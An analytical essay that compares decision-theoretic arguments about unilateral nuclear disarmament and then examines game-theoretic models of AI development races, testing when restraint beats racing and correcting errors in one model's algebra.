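In *Immoral Risks*, the philosopher Douglas Lackey (1985) summarises an argument he had published three years earlier. He compared the two-sided nuclear war most likely to develop under deterrence with the one-sided attack most likely to follow American disarmament, and estimated that the two-sided war would cause at least fifteen times as many casualties. If the aim is to save lives, deterrence is therefore better only if an attack on a disarmed America would be more than fifteen times as likely as nuclear war under deterrence, which Lackey did not believe.

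Lackey's argument allows the choice of policy to change the chance of war, and even allows disarmament to make a nuclear attack much more likely, so it avoids the fallacy that Jeffrey found in the dominance argument for disarmament. On Lackey's argument, if the chance of war under deterrence is 2 per cent, disarming saves lives on average unless it raises the chance of attack above 30 per cent. If the chance under deterrence is more than one in fifteen, disarming saves lives on average even if an attack is certain to follow.

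A hypothetical case in Lackey's *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence* (1986) helps show how much depends on the number of deaths. A country that will never strike first can build a machine that is sure to retaliate, which cuts the chance of a nuclear attack from 90 to 10 per cent. Its retaliation would not add substantially to the number of deaths. Lackey says many people would think it permissible to build the machine. But if a war with retaliation killed fifteen times as many people as an attack without it, the machine would raise the expected number of deaths by two thirds, even though it prevented eight out of nine attacks.

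The ratio of fifteen to one depends on whose deaths count. Retaliation accounts for much of the difference in deaths between a two-sided war and a one-sided attack, and a government that cared only about its own citizens would not count most of those deaths. A much smaller reduction in the chance of attack would then be enough to justify deterrence. Lackey has a reason for counting everyone, because by his figures the countries that practised nuclear deterrence had only 33 per cent of the world's population, and the rest shared the risk. But this is a moral reason, and it doesn't show that disarming would have served the United States.

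Lackey's argument also won't persuade someone who accepts the usual defence of deterrence, that war is very unlikely with it and a Soviet attack is nearly certain without it. If the chances are 1 per cent with deterrence and 90 per cent without it, deterrence makes war ninety times less likely and easily passes the test. In his 1986 review, Lackey criticises the philosopher Anthony Kenny for answering this defence by saying that nobody knows the probabilities. Lackey thinks it better to argue at length that the estimates are false, and he needs to do so because his own case against deterrence depends on a ratio of probabilities.

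### Avoiding disaster when nobody has reliable numbers

Gregory Kavka had proposed a different method in 1980. He described deterrence as carrying a smaller risk of a worse disaster, nuclear war, and disarmament as carrying a greater risk of a lesser one, Soviet domination. His method was for people who could tell which disaster was worse and which was more likely, but had no reliable numbers for either. Under his disaster avoidance principle, which McMahan quotes, they should choose the option that "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". Unlike a comparison of only the worst results, this takes the probabilities into account.

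In the table above, the chance of some disaster is 12 per cent with weapons and 42 per cent without them, so under the principle it is better to keep them. The principle is attractive when both disasters would be intolerable. For example, a patient might accept a 5 per cent risk of dying in an operation to escape a 60 per cent risk of paralysis, even if death would be worse. But under the principle the choice is the same whether domination is a tenth as bad as war or a thousandth as bad. McMahan notes that Kavka accepted one limit, which is that if nuclear war is likely under deterrence, keeping the disaster small matters more than trying to avoid disaster altogether.

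McMahan also argues that Kavka's rankings may not be enough to apply the principle. Kavka assumes that war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament. But an armed country might also be dominated, and a disarmed one might still suffer a nuclear war. Suppose deterrence carries a 10 per cent chance of war, while disarmament carries a 20 per cent chance of domination and a 2 per cent chance of war. If deterrence also carries a 5 per cent chance of domination, its total risk is 15 per cent, against 22 per cent for disarmament. If that chance is 15 per cent instead, the total risk under deterrence is 25 per cent and the principle recommends disarming, even though Kavka's ranking still holds.

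Kavka's conclusion follows from rankings alone only if domination under deterrence is also no more likely than war after disarmament. McMahan thinks this is questionable, partly because supporters of deterrence themselves warned that small weaknesses in the American arsenal could let the Soviet Union force a surrender. If they were right, deterrence prevented domination less reliably than Kavka's argument requires.

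Stefánsson observes in *Catastrophic Risk* that the rational response to such a risk may depend on whether people have numerical probabilities, only comparisons of likelihood, or neither. Lackey's test requires at least a rough number, because someone who can't tell whether deterrence makes war five or fifty times less likely can't apply it. Kavka's principle requires less information but ignores how much worse one disaster is than the other. Kavka later disputed Lackey's conclusion in "Doubts about Unilateral Nuclear Disarmament" (1983), and Lackey replied the same year in *Disarmament Revisited*.

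### Would disarming make war less likely?

McMahan thinks unilateral disarmament would make nuclear war less likely. A country without nuclear weapons can't use them first, and it has no missiles for a nervous enemy to destroy before they are launched. It can't start a nuclear war by accident, and an accidental Soviet launch would not lead to an exchange. McMahan also expects the competition for new weapons to slow down with one of the two main competitors gone, and he thinks fewer countries might want weapons of their own. The Soviet Union would have less to fear and might even cut its own arsenal, because much of it was aimed at American missile silos and bomber bases. According to *Unilateral Initiatives*, believers in unilateral disarmament expect the other side to follow and think the military risks are smaller than those of a continued build-up.

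The claims about first strikes and American accidents are the most certain, since they follow from having no weapons. The others are predictions about how foreign governments would react, and they could be wrong.

McMahan credits Russell Hardin, another participant in the debate, with identifying two ways American disarmament might lead to nuclear war. The Soviet Union might attack the United States to stop it from rearming, or it might feel free to strike China. McMahan replies that an attack to prevent rearmament would have to destroy America's many nuclear reactors, which would spread fallout around the world. He also thinks the United States was extremely unlikely to retaliate on China's behalf anyway, so the Soviet Union must have had other reasons for not attacking China.

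A more obvious objection is that an unarmed country can't deter a nuclear attack. McMahan thinks the Soviet Union's most plausible motive for attacking a country that no longer threatened it would be conquest. It might use a few nuclear weapons, or threaten to, to force a surrender. He counts this as domination rather than nuclear war, because by "nuclear war" he means the extensive use of nuclear weapons. That is reasonable, since a few strikes would be far less destructive than a full exchange. But it makes the claim that disarming reduces the chance of nuclear war partly true by definition, and the attacks that deterrence might have prevented now count among the harms of domination. McMahan accepts that including them makes domination worse.

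Disarming could also make conventional war more likely, for example in Western Europe. McMahan answers that strong conventional defences can deter an invasion by denying the invader any gain, and that NATO's European members alone had a larger combined economy than the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. The historical evidence on whether nuclear weapons affect conventional war is mixed. *Nuclear Disarmament* (Nelson 2009), a preprint on whether risk analysis can inform the debate, cites a 1984 study by Kugler that found no evidence that nuclear weapons had made relations between the major nuclear powers more stable. A group of studies from 2009 found that nuclear weapons don't change how often conflicts occur but do make them shorter and less intense. If so, disarming might make conventional wars longer and more intense, but not more frequent.

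### Which game, and which alternatives?

David Gauthier treated disarmament as a prisoner's dilemma, in which disarming alone is the worst result for either side. Lackey and McMahan in effect reject that ranking, holding that disarming alone is better than mutual deterrence, at least when everyone's losses count. A country that ranks the results their way does better to disarm even if its rival stays armed, so it is not in a prisoner's dilemma. If it would still rather be the only armed country than have neither side armed, it has the preferences of a player in chicken. If it would rather neither side were armed, restraint is its best choice whatever the other side does.

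A country that accepts Gauthier's ranking might try to escape the dilemma by disarming only when it expects the other side to do so too. But it may be mistaken and disarm alone. Suppose each side values mutual disarmament at 0, mutual deterrence at −10 and disarming alone at −30. Compared with both staying armed, disarming gains 10 when the expectation is right and loses 20 when it is wrong, so it is the better choice only if the expectation is right more than two thirds of the time.

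An argument that disarming alone is better than deterrence doesn't show that it is better than an agreement for both sides to disarm, the alternative named in the title of Hardin's 1983 contribution, "Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament". It also doesn't rule out other ways of staying armed. Sterba notes that Lackey compared disarmament with two armed strategies, which Lackey called victory and détente. McMahan says he is defending unilateral disarmament only against the deterrence policy of the time.

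McMahan takes seriously one alternative, minimal deterrence, which means keeping the smallest arsenal that can reliably deter a nuclear attack. He suggests it might be better than existing policy in some respects and worse in none, because it could reduce the danger of war without weakening deterrence. That depends on whether a smaller arsenal would still deter.

### When fewer missiles are more dangerous

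Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito studied this problem in "Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?" (1984). In their model, two countries have stocks of missiles that they can fire at each other's missiles or cities. A country deters its rival if enough of its missiles would survive a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage in return. A country can attack if it would find the damage from retaliation acceptable.

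Suppose each missile fired in a surprise attack destroys half an enemy missile on average, and that retaliation by 100 missiles is just enough to deter. These figures are invented, and so are the results for two equal stocks:

| Missiles on each side | Missiles left after a surprise attack | Does each side deter the other? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | Yes |
| 300 | 150 | Yes |
| 150 | 75 | No |

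If both sides cut their stocks from 1,000 missiles to 150, either can attack first and survive the reply. Each knows that the other can do this, so each has a reason to strike first, and disarmament has made war more likely. A build-up from 150 missiles to 300 restores deterrence and makes war less likely. According to Nelson, Kenneth Waltz's theory of nuclear deterrence also implies that the danger is greatest when only one or a few states have nuclear weapons, and the world might have to pass through that stage on the way to disarmament.

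A country disarming alone needs 100 missiles plus half its rival's stock to deter an attack. If the rival has 1,000 missiles, the country can go down to 600. Below that, the rival can attack and face only bearable retaliation. But the disarming country never becomes able to attack safely itself, because the rival always has more than enough missiles left to retaliate. So the mutual fear of a surprise attack, which makes two small arsenals so dangerous, does not arise.

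More missiles don't always strengthen deterrence either. If each missile carries several warheads and destroys 1.5 enemy missiles on average, a country with 1,000 missiles can wipe out an equal force with 667 of them. Equal forces then can't deter, however large they are. This supports McMahan's complaint about the arms race, which produced missiles with multiple warheads and, as those missiles became more accurate, fears of a first strike.

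The model describes which side could attack with losses it could bear, but not which side would want to, and it leaves out accidents, which may become more likely as arsenals grow. So it can't show that the United States should have kept its weapons. It does show that the danger need not rise or fall steadily with the number of weapons. One cut can make war less likely and the next more likely, so "arming" and "disarming" may be too crude as options.

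### Future generations

McMahan's most distinctive argument is about future generations, whose existence he considers extremely important. Nuclear war could end the human race or leave far fewer people living much worse lives, which would make it very much worse than domination.

A defender of deterrence might reply that concern for future people supports the opposite conclusion. If deterrence fails and everyone dies, there will be no future people to suffer, whereas if the Soviet Union takes over, future people will have to live with it. McMahan answers with a point from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Soviet domination would change who met whom and when they had children, so after some time nobody alive would have existed otherwise. If their lives were worth living, domination would not have made them worse off. Any reason to spare future generations from domination must then be impersonal,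 meaning that it does not depend on harm to particular people. McMahan thinks that, from an impersonal point of view, the existence of future generations matters more than their freedom from Soviet rule, which was unlikely to last for ever.

McMahan also argues that creating a person with a good life benefits that person. Most people agree that it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be too miserable to be worth living, and he thinks the best explanation is that doing so would harm that person. But if coming into existence can harm someone, it can also benefit someone, and we have some reason to provide benefits. Critics can reject this step on the grounds that a person who never exists has lost nothing. McMahan replies that, on that view, an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody. A policy that gave small benefits to living people but caused a lasting decline in the quality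 of life would then be acceptable, because it too would change who was born and so would be worse for nobody.

Suppose this argument raises the loss from war from 100 to 10,000, while the loss from domination is 30. The country in the first table should then disarm if doing so cuts the chance of war by more than about 0.11 percentage points, even though it increases the chance of domination by 38 percentage points. But a greater loss from war strengthens the case for whichever policy makes war less likely. If disarming instead raises the chance of war by a tenth of a percentage point, the same concern for future generations is a powerful reason to keep the weapons. McMahan's argument makes the effect of disarmament on the chance of war more important, but it doesn't show whether disarmament raises or lowers that chance.

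### Estimating the probabilities

The best-known estimates of these risks focus on what happens if countries keep their weapons. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, puts the chance of a major nuclear war under deterrence at about 1 per cent a year, by which he means between a third of a per cent and 3 per cent. At 1 per cent, a child who lives for 85 years is more likely than not to experience such a war.

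Hellman arrives at this figure of 1 per cent a year by setting an upper and a lower limit. He thinks 10 per cent is too high because the world had survived 66 years of deterrence, which he dates from 1955, and at that rate the chance of surviving so long would have been only about one in a thousand. He thinks 0.1 per cent is too low because it would mean that deterrence could continue for about a thousand years before war became a serious prospect. At the rate of one Cuban missile crisis in 66 years, that period would include about fifteen such crises, and he thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

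The upper limit on the annual risk is well supported, but the years without war are weak evidence for the lower one. The chance of 66 peaceful years is about 52 per cent if the annual risk is 1 per cent and about 94 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent, so the record would be unsurprising at either level. The lower limit depends mainly on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and people who lived through it disagreed widely. President Kennedy put the chance of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the chance of a nuclear exchange at one in a hundred. If one such crisis happens every 66 years, Kennedy's range gives an annual risk of about 0.5 to 0.8 per cent from these crises alone, and Bundy's figure gives about 0.015 per cent. If Bundy's figure applied to each of the fifteen crises, the chance that at least one would end in nuclear war is only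 14 per cent.

Hellman has good reason to doubt the lowest estimates. American officials did not know at the time that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet forces on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. A member of one submarine's crew later reported that the captain had ordered its nuclear torpedo armed before another officer talked him out of it. Hellman suggests there was about a 25 per cent chance that the crew would have used it, but this is a judgement rather than a measured frequency. He calls his analysis a beginning and asks for more detailed work. His 1 per cent estimate is best taken as a reasoned guess that could be several times too high or too low.

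Nelson's preprint sets out what else a comparison requires. Let *a* be the annual rate of nuclear catastrophe in an armed world, *d* the rate after worldwide disarmament, and *t* the risk of catastrophe during the change from one to the other. If nuclear weapons don't reduce the harm from conventional wars, disarmament is better when

*a* > *d* + *γt*,

where *γ* is the discount rate, the rate at which a harm counts for less with each year that it lies in the future. Suppose *a* is 1 per cent, *d* is 0.4 per cent and *t* is 15 per cent. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.85 per cent, so disarmament is better. At 5 per cent it is 1.15 per cent, so the world should stay armed. People who agree on every risk can still disagree about disarmament because they differ on how much the future matters.

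Nelson also considers treating a nuclear catastrophe as infinitely bad, so that the aim is to delay it as long as possible. With the same figures, the expected wait is 100 years in an armed world and about 212 years with disarmament, so disarmament is better. But someone who wants to minimise the highest risk that any generation faces will stay armed, because the risk is concentrated in the transition and falls on the generation that disarms, while later generations get most of the benefit.

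The inequality is only as reliable as its inputs, and Nelson accepts that there is no real evidence for *d* or *t*, because the world has never tried to give up nuclear weapons. The inequality also applies to disarmament by everyone. If only one side disarms, *d* has to include attacks by a rival that is still armed, and the comparison needs another term for domination.

Lackey's ratio shows how much the missing figure matters for one-sided disarmament. If the annual risk of war under deterrence is Hellman's 1 per cent, deterrence saves lives on average only if a disarmed America would face an annual risk of attack above 15 per cent. If the risk under deterrence is the 0.015 per cent that follows from Bundy's estimate, the risk of attack only has to be above about 0.23 per cent. A supporter of deterrence could easily believe that the risk of attack is above 0.23 per cent but doubt that it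 is above 15 per cent. Near misses such as the Cuban crisis offer some evidence about the risks of deterrence, but there is no similar record of how often a rival attacks a superpower that has given up its nuclear weapons.

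## Does a catastrophe that everyone suffers cancel out of the decision?

People who model technology races face a gap in the evidence like the one in the disarmament debate. Nobody has measured how much safer the world becomes if one side holds back while its rival carries on, so each modeller assumes an answer. That assumption largely determines whether restraint can be best whatever the rival does.

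Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how much care to take. Care slows a team down but makes its system safer. Polborn (2025) points out in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that only one team succeeds, and the chance of disaster depends on that team's care alone. A team's care therefore makes everyone safer only if that team still wins.

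### How the loss drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the boldest claim in favour of racing, which is that no catastrophe is bad enough to deter a party once a race for artificial general intelligence is under way. In his model, whichever of two parties deploys its system first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Let *V* be the value of a safe system, *π* the probability that the system is safe, and *D* each party's loss from a catastrophe. The leader pays an investment cost of *I*, and the follower receives a share *S* of the value. The expected payoffs are

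leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines. Tan sets the two payoffs equal to find the value at which a party would rather lead than follow. The loss cancels, leaving

*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

He calls this the cancellation effect. Suppose the system is 90 per cent likely to be safe, the investment costs 1 and the follower gets nothing. A party then prefers to lead if the system is worth more than about 1.1, whether a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 or a million.

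A party can prefer to lead even when it expects to lose by doing so. If the system is worth 5 and a catastrophe is a loss of 100, the leader's expected payoff is −6.5 and the follower's is −10. Leading has a positive expected payoff only if the system is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*), which is about 12.2 with these numbers. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here 1.1 to 12.2, the "suicide region". Within it, each party rushes to deploy a system even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody deployed one.

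The draft contains two errors in the algebra, though neither affects the main result. Tan's condition for the region to exist still includes *V*, which doesn't appear in the inequality he starts from. Solving that inequality gives

*D* > *SI* / ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *π*)),

as long as the follower's share is below one half. If the follower gets nothing, any loss at all creates the region. If it gets a fifth, the loss has to exceed about 3.3. This corrected condition also agrees with the share that Tan later calculates would close the region. The other error is a sign. He states that the lower threshold minus the upper one increases with *D*, but it decreases. The width of the region is the upper threshold minus the lower one, and that does increase, as he says.

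This widening leaves the point at which the parties deploy unchanged, so worse catastrophes don't cause more racing. If the loss rises from 100 to 1,000, the upper threshold rises from 12.2 to about 112. A party with a system worth 50 deploys in both cases, but its expected payoff falls from 34 to −56.

### Who deploys if we don't?

The follower bears the full expected loss because Tan assumes that if we wait, the rival deploys on the same date and with the same chance of disaster. Deploying then adds no risk, so the size of the loss doesn't affect the decision. Tan writes that waiting "has no impact on the likelihood of global catastrophe". His algebra starts from this assumption, so it isn't evidence for it.

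Comparing the leader with the follower also leaves out the possibility that neither party deploys, which is worth 0 to each. Let *r* be the probability that the rival deploys if we don't. If the follower gets nothing, waiting is worth −*r*(1 − *π*)*D*, and we should deploy only if

*πV* − *I* > (1 − *r*)(1 − *π*)*D*.

The loss cancels out of the decision only if *r*, the probability that the rival deploys, is exactly 1. If the system is worth 5 and the catastrophe is a loss of 100, we should wait unless the rival is more than 65 per cent likely to deploy. If the loss is 1,000, that threshold rises to 96.5 per cent. Unless the rival is certain to deploy, a large enough catastrophe makes waiting the better choice.

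Tan also predicts that "warning shots", disasters that people survive, will fail to slow the race. In his formula they have a small effect. If both parties believed after a warning shot that their systems were only 50 per cent likely to be safe, each would need a system worth 2, rather than 1.1, before it preferred to lead. But the effect is much larger if the rival might not deploy. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100 and a system is worth 5, we should wait after such a warning shot unless the rival is at least 97 per cent likely to deploy.

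The assumption that the rival deploys at the same date matters too, because in Tan's model a system becomes safer the longer its developers work on safety. He gives the probability that a system is safe as *π* = 1 − e^(−*λτ*), where *τ* is the time spent on research and *λ* is the rate of progress. If *λ* is 0.1 a month, a system is about 90 per cent likely to be safe after 23 months. Suppose that, if we hold back, the rival deploys three months later than we would have. The risk of catastrophe then falls from 10 to about 7.4 per cent. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, leading is still better, but by only 0.9 instead of 3.5. If it means a loss of 1,000, waiting is better by about 22.

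Other researchers let the date vary. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), two states decide in each period whether to use a technology that endangers both or wait until they understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reports that a state behind in such a race doesn't use the risky technology until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. In those cases, a leader that waited would not immediately leave the decision to its rival.

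Tan contrasts his race with a nuclear standoff, in which he assumes that a side that waits survives and gets a payoff of about 0. The value that would justify a first strike therefore rises with the harm a nuclear war would do. His formula for the standoff is the same as his upper threshold for AI when the follower gets nothing. So in his model, a larger catastrophe deters a nuclear attack but not an AI deployment only because he gives waiting a different payoff in each case.

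He allows that waiting is safe for an AI developer in one case, when reliable monitoring shows that its rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. The developer can then stop worrying about losing and take the catastrophe fully into account. But he expects monitoring to be dangerous near the end of the race, because a trailing developer that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

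Tan defends his assumption by saying he is describing a race already in progress, where the opponent accelerates by default. That may be right for a developer certain that its competitor will deploy next week, but it is much less convincing for a government deciding whether to start a programme that will take years.

His two remedies don't depend on the size of the catastrophe in the way deterrence does. He proposes making the leader deposit money that it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader pays this penalty, so it doesn't cancel out of the decision. He also proposes sharing the prize, which reduces the private gain from leading. With a 90 per cent chance of safety, a catastrophe that costs 100 and an investment of 1, closing the suicide region would require giving the follower about 48 per cent of the value.

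### The saviour premium

Tan's second result shows how quickly the loss comes back once the two systems differ in safety. Suppose a party thinks its own system is safe with probability *π*(self) and its rival's with probability *π*(rival). If the follower gets nothing, the advantage of leading is

*π*(self) × *V* − *I* + *D* × (*π*(self) − *π*(rival)).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. If we think our system is 90 per cent likely to be safe and the rival's 80 per cent, and a catastrophe does 100 units of harm, the premium is 10. With a system worth 5, the other terms add up to only 3.5. We would prefer to lead even if our system were worth nothing, because leading would stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. The marginal risk of deploying is −10 percentage points in this case, so a worse catastrophe strengthens the case for racing.

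Under the same formula, waiting can be the better choice. If we think the rival's system is 95 per cent likely to be safe, the last term is −5, and letting the rival go first leaves us better off by 1.5. Tan considers only parties that think they are safer than their rivals. He interprets public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as examples of that belief.

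If each party thinks its own system is the safer one, but both are 80 per cent likely to be safe, each hurries to prevent a risk no greater than the one it creates. Tan connects this with what Bostrom and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic member of a group decides for everyone because any member can take a risky step alone.

The premium also depends on whether the leader can stop the follower from deploying later. Suppose the rival will deploy its 80 per cent safe system whatever we do, and the two dangers are independent. Deploying our 90 per cent safe system then raises the total risk from 20 to 28 per cent. A developer that is confident in its own safety work therefore also needs a reason to think that winning would keep the less careful system out of use.

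### When only the first system counts

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* includes the comparison that Tan leaves out, in which the rival holds back. Winning is worth *W*, losing is worth −*W*, and doom costs both sides |*D*|. If neither side builds, each gets 0. Let *q* be the probability that the winner loses control of its system. A side that races alone expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *q*|*D*|, which is below 0 if

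*q* > *W* / (*W* + |*D*|).

Above this threshold, neither side wants to break a mutual pause.

If the rival races, our expected payoff from racing is −*q*|*D*|, because each side is equally likely to win and the gains and losses average out. Our expected payoff from restraint is −(1 − *q*)*W* − *q*|*D*|. The doom term, −*q*|*D*|, appears in both payoffs and cancels, as it does for Tan, so racing is better by (1 − *q*)*W* unless doom is certain. Tan and the post's author therefore agree that racing is better against a rival that is sure to race. They reach opposite overall conclusions because the author thinks mutual restraint is possible, while Tan starts from a race that has already begun.

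The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argues that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a country can build a warhead without firing it, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that holds back can't retaliate if its rival secretly succeeds. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives a threshold of 50% only if doom is no worse than winning is good.

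Ash's worry about a secret project is harder to answer, and the post's author accepts that verification is the difficult part. But the payoffs tell us how much confidence a side needs. Restraint has the higher expected payoff if the probability that the rival holds back is above (1 − *q*)*W* / (*q*|*D*|). When doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this gives:

| Probability that the winner loses control | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
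|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

Restraint isn't dominant in any of these rows. Yet a side that thinks the risk is 50 per cent should hold back even if it is fairly sure that its rival is cheating. The lack of retaliation, which Ash treats as decisive, matters less as the danger increases, because a secret project is then less likely to give the cheat a victory.

Restraint can dominate if, contrary to the post's main assumption, the loser's system is also dangerous. Suppose that when the winner's system turns out to be safe, a losing racer's system causes doom with probability *m*. Restraint is then the better reply to a racing rival if *m*|*D*| > *W*, whatever the risk from the winner's system, unless that system is certain to cause doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint dominates when the winner's system has more than a 10 per cent chance of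 causing doom and the loser's has more than about an 11 per cent chance.

### One cell in RAND's table

Abraham and colleagues also describe a race that one country wins, but in their report careful countries keep developing. Each country chooses between its normal pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to come first, but a careful country has a less than even chance against an accelerating one. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount *c*.

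Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a 25 per cent chance of beating an accelerating one. The payoffs are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 6 | 4 − *c* |
| Accelerate | 8 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 2 whatever the value of *c*, because *c* appears in both rows. If the rival is careful, accelerating is still better when *c* is below 2, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is above 2, being careful is the better reply to a careful rival, and the game is an assurance game, which the researchers call a coordination game.

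They recognise that the result would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. It would also change if the catastrophe depended on who won. In the top right cell, the careful country sometimes comes first, but both countries still suffer the full loss from the rival's haste. If they suffered it only when the accelerating country won, the careful country's payoff against an accelerating rival would be 4 − 0.75*c*, and carefulness would be dominant if *c* were above 8. The prizes and the chances of winning would be unchanged, but a careful country that won would prevent the catastrophe.

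In an appendix, the researchers consider a case where being careful makes a country more likely to come first. Careful development is then best whatever the other side does, because it brings both a larger private gain and less danger. They think this case is unrealistic, though they mention elsewhere that haste could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that slows development. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), adds existential risks that accumulate and suggests that they could create conditions for cooperation.

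### A careful state that can still win

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that a careful winner can prevent the catastrophe, and so they find cases where restraint is dominant. Two states compete to develop superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system, while a state that pauses and wins has no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1. A catastrophe causes each state a loss of *C*.

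The chance of winning depends on the gap in capability between the states and on a number, *σ*, that sets how much an advantage counts. For two equally capable states, one that pauses while the other races wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(0.15/*σ*)). This is 32 per cent if *σ* is 0.2 and 18 per cent if *σ* is 0.1. Pausing while the rival races therefore reduces the total risk from 15 per cent to about 10.2 per cent in the first case and 12.3 per cent in the second.

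The table shows what racing adds for equal states in a winner-takes-all race. The last column is the private gain divided by the marginal risk, calculated before rounding:

| *σ* | Rival | Added chance of a safe win | Added risk of catastrophe | Restraint is better if *C* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | pauses | 7.7 points | 10.2 points | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | races | 10.4 points | 4.8 points | 2.2 |
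| 0.1 | pauses | 19.5 points | 12.3 points | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | races | 24.3 points | 2.7 points | 8.9 |

If *σ* is 0.2, a state should pause whatever its rival does once a catastrophe is 2.2 times as bad as winning is good. If *σ* is 0.1, the catastrophe has to be 8.9 times as bad, because a pausing state then has less chance of winning, so it gives up more of the prize and prevents less of the danger.

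Varying the cost of the catastrophe while keeping *σ* at 0.2 produces three different games:

| *C* | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Assurance game |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Restraint dominates |

Roussel and colleagues call the case where both states pause "Safe Harmony". When one state is ahead, the result can instead be "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose *σ* is 0.2 and the leader would win 73 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. In a winner-takes-all race, pausing is best for the leader whatever the laggard does if *C* exceeds about 0.7. The laggard will race even against a pausing leader unless *C* exceeds about 1.6. If *C* is 1.2, the leader should therefore pause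 and the laggard should race, whatever the other does. The leader still wins 56 per cent of the time, and its restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 6.6 per cent.

This is the clearest case for one-sided restraint in any of these models, but it depends on an unusual meaning of "pause". Roussel and colleagues describe a pause as a temporary halt to maximise safety, but in their equations a pausing state can still win, and if both states pause, one of them is sure to develop superintelligence safely. That is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. If a pausing state could not win, pausing would leave the risk at 15 per cent whenever the rival raced, and restraint would not be the better reply, however harmful the catastrophe.

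Their interpretation of *σ* is also doubtful. They treat it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and conclude that this favours restraint. But in their model one state always wins. Increasing *σ* makes the winner more random, so a state gains less by cutting corners. The calculations therefore support restraint when haste gives little advantage, but don't show what a state should do if superintelligence may be impossible.

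Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 per cent risk after looking at surveys of AI researchers, but they also use it to set how much speed a state gains by racing. If the risk is 5 per cent and *σ* stays at 0.2, the cost needed to make restraint dominant falls from 2.2 to about 1.7. Restraint looks easier to justify when racing is less dangerous, because the model assumes that a state then gains less speed by racing. In reality a state might gain a lot of speed for a small increase in risk, and restraint would then be much harder to justify.

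The researchers list several limitations of their model. States choose only once, and the race ends when one of them succeeds, although a real loser might go on to build its own system. If both systems eventually arrived and their dangers were independent, joining a race the rival had already entered would raise the risk of catastrophe from 15 to about 27.8 per cent. That would strengthen the case for restraint, but a careful winner could no longer prevent a catastrophe caused by the rival's system.

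Roussel and colleagues also argue that people increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. The thresholds depend on how bad a government thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't establish that ratio for any government.

### The most reckless developer

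In Polborn's model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its own system, rather than choosing between racing and restraint. Looser restrictions make the system stronger, which helps the developer win a prize, but everyone suffers a catastrophe if the least restricted system passes a danger point that nobody knows in advance. Every developer has a usable system, unlike in the races with one successful project.

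Suppose our system is more tightly restricted than a rival's. Loosening ours to the rival's level improves our chance of winning without adding any risk, but loosening it further adds risk. In any equilibrium where nobody chooses at random, all the developers therefore settle on the same level of restriction. A developer that tightens its restrictions alone makes nobody safer, so this is another case where one racer is enough to put everyone at risk.

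The developer that cares most about winning determines which levels can last. If it would gain by going beyond the common level, the others will follow it, even if they value the prize much less. Polborn illustrates the opposite extreme with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. Compton recalled that when he first heard a bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the ocean, he thought it would be better to submit to the Nazis than take that chance. In the model, somebody with this attitude puts no value on winning. But anyone who values it even slightly has a reason to match a looser rival, because matching adds no danger.

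The resulting risk can be high even if everyone fears the catastrophe much more than they want to win. In one of Polborn's examples, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and the risk rises in proportion to how loose the loosest system is. For two developers, his formula gives a risk in the safest equilibrium of about 6.7 per cent when a stronger system gives a moderate advantage, and about 42 per cent when even a small lead is nearly decisive. Having no restrictions at all is always another equilibrium.

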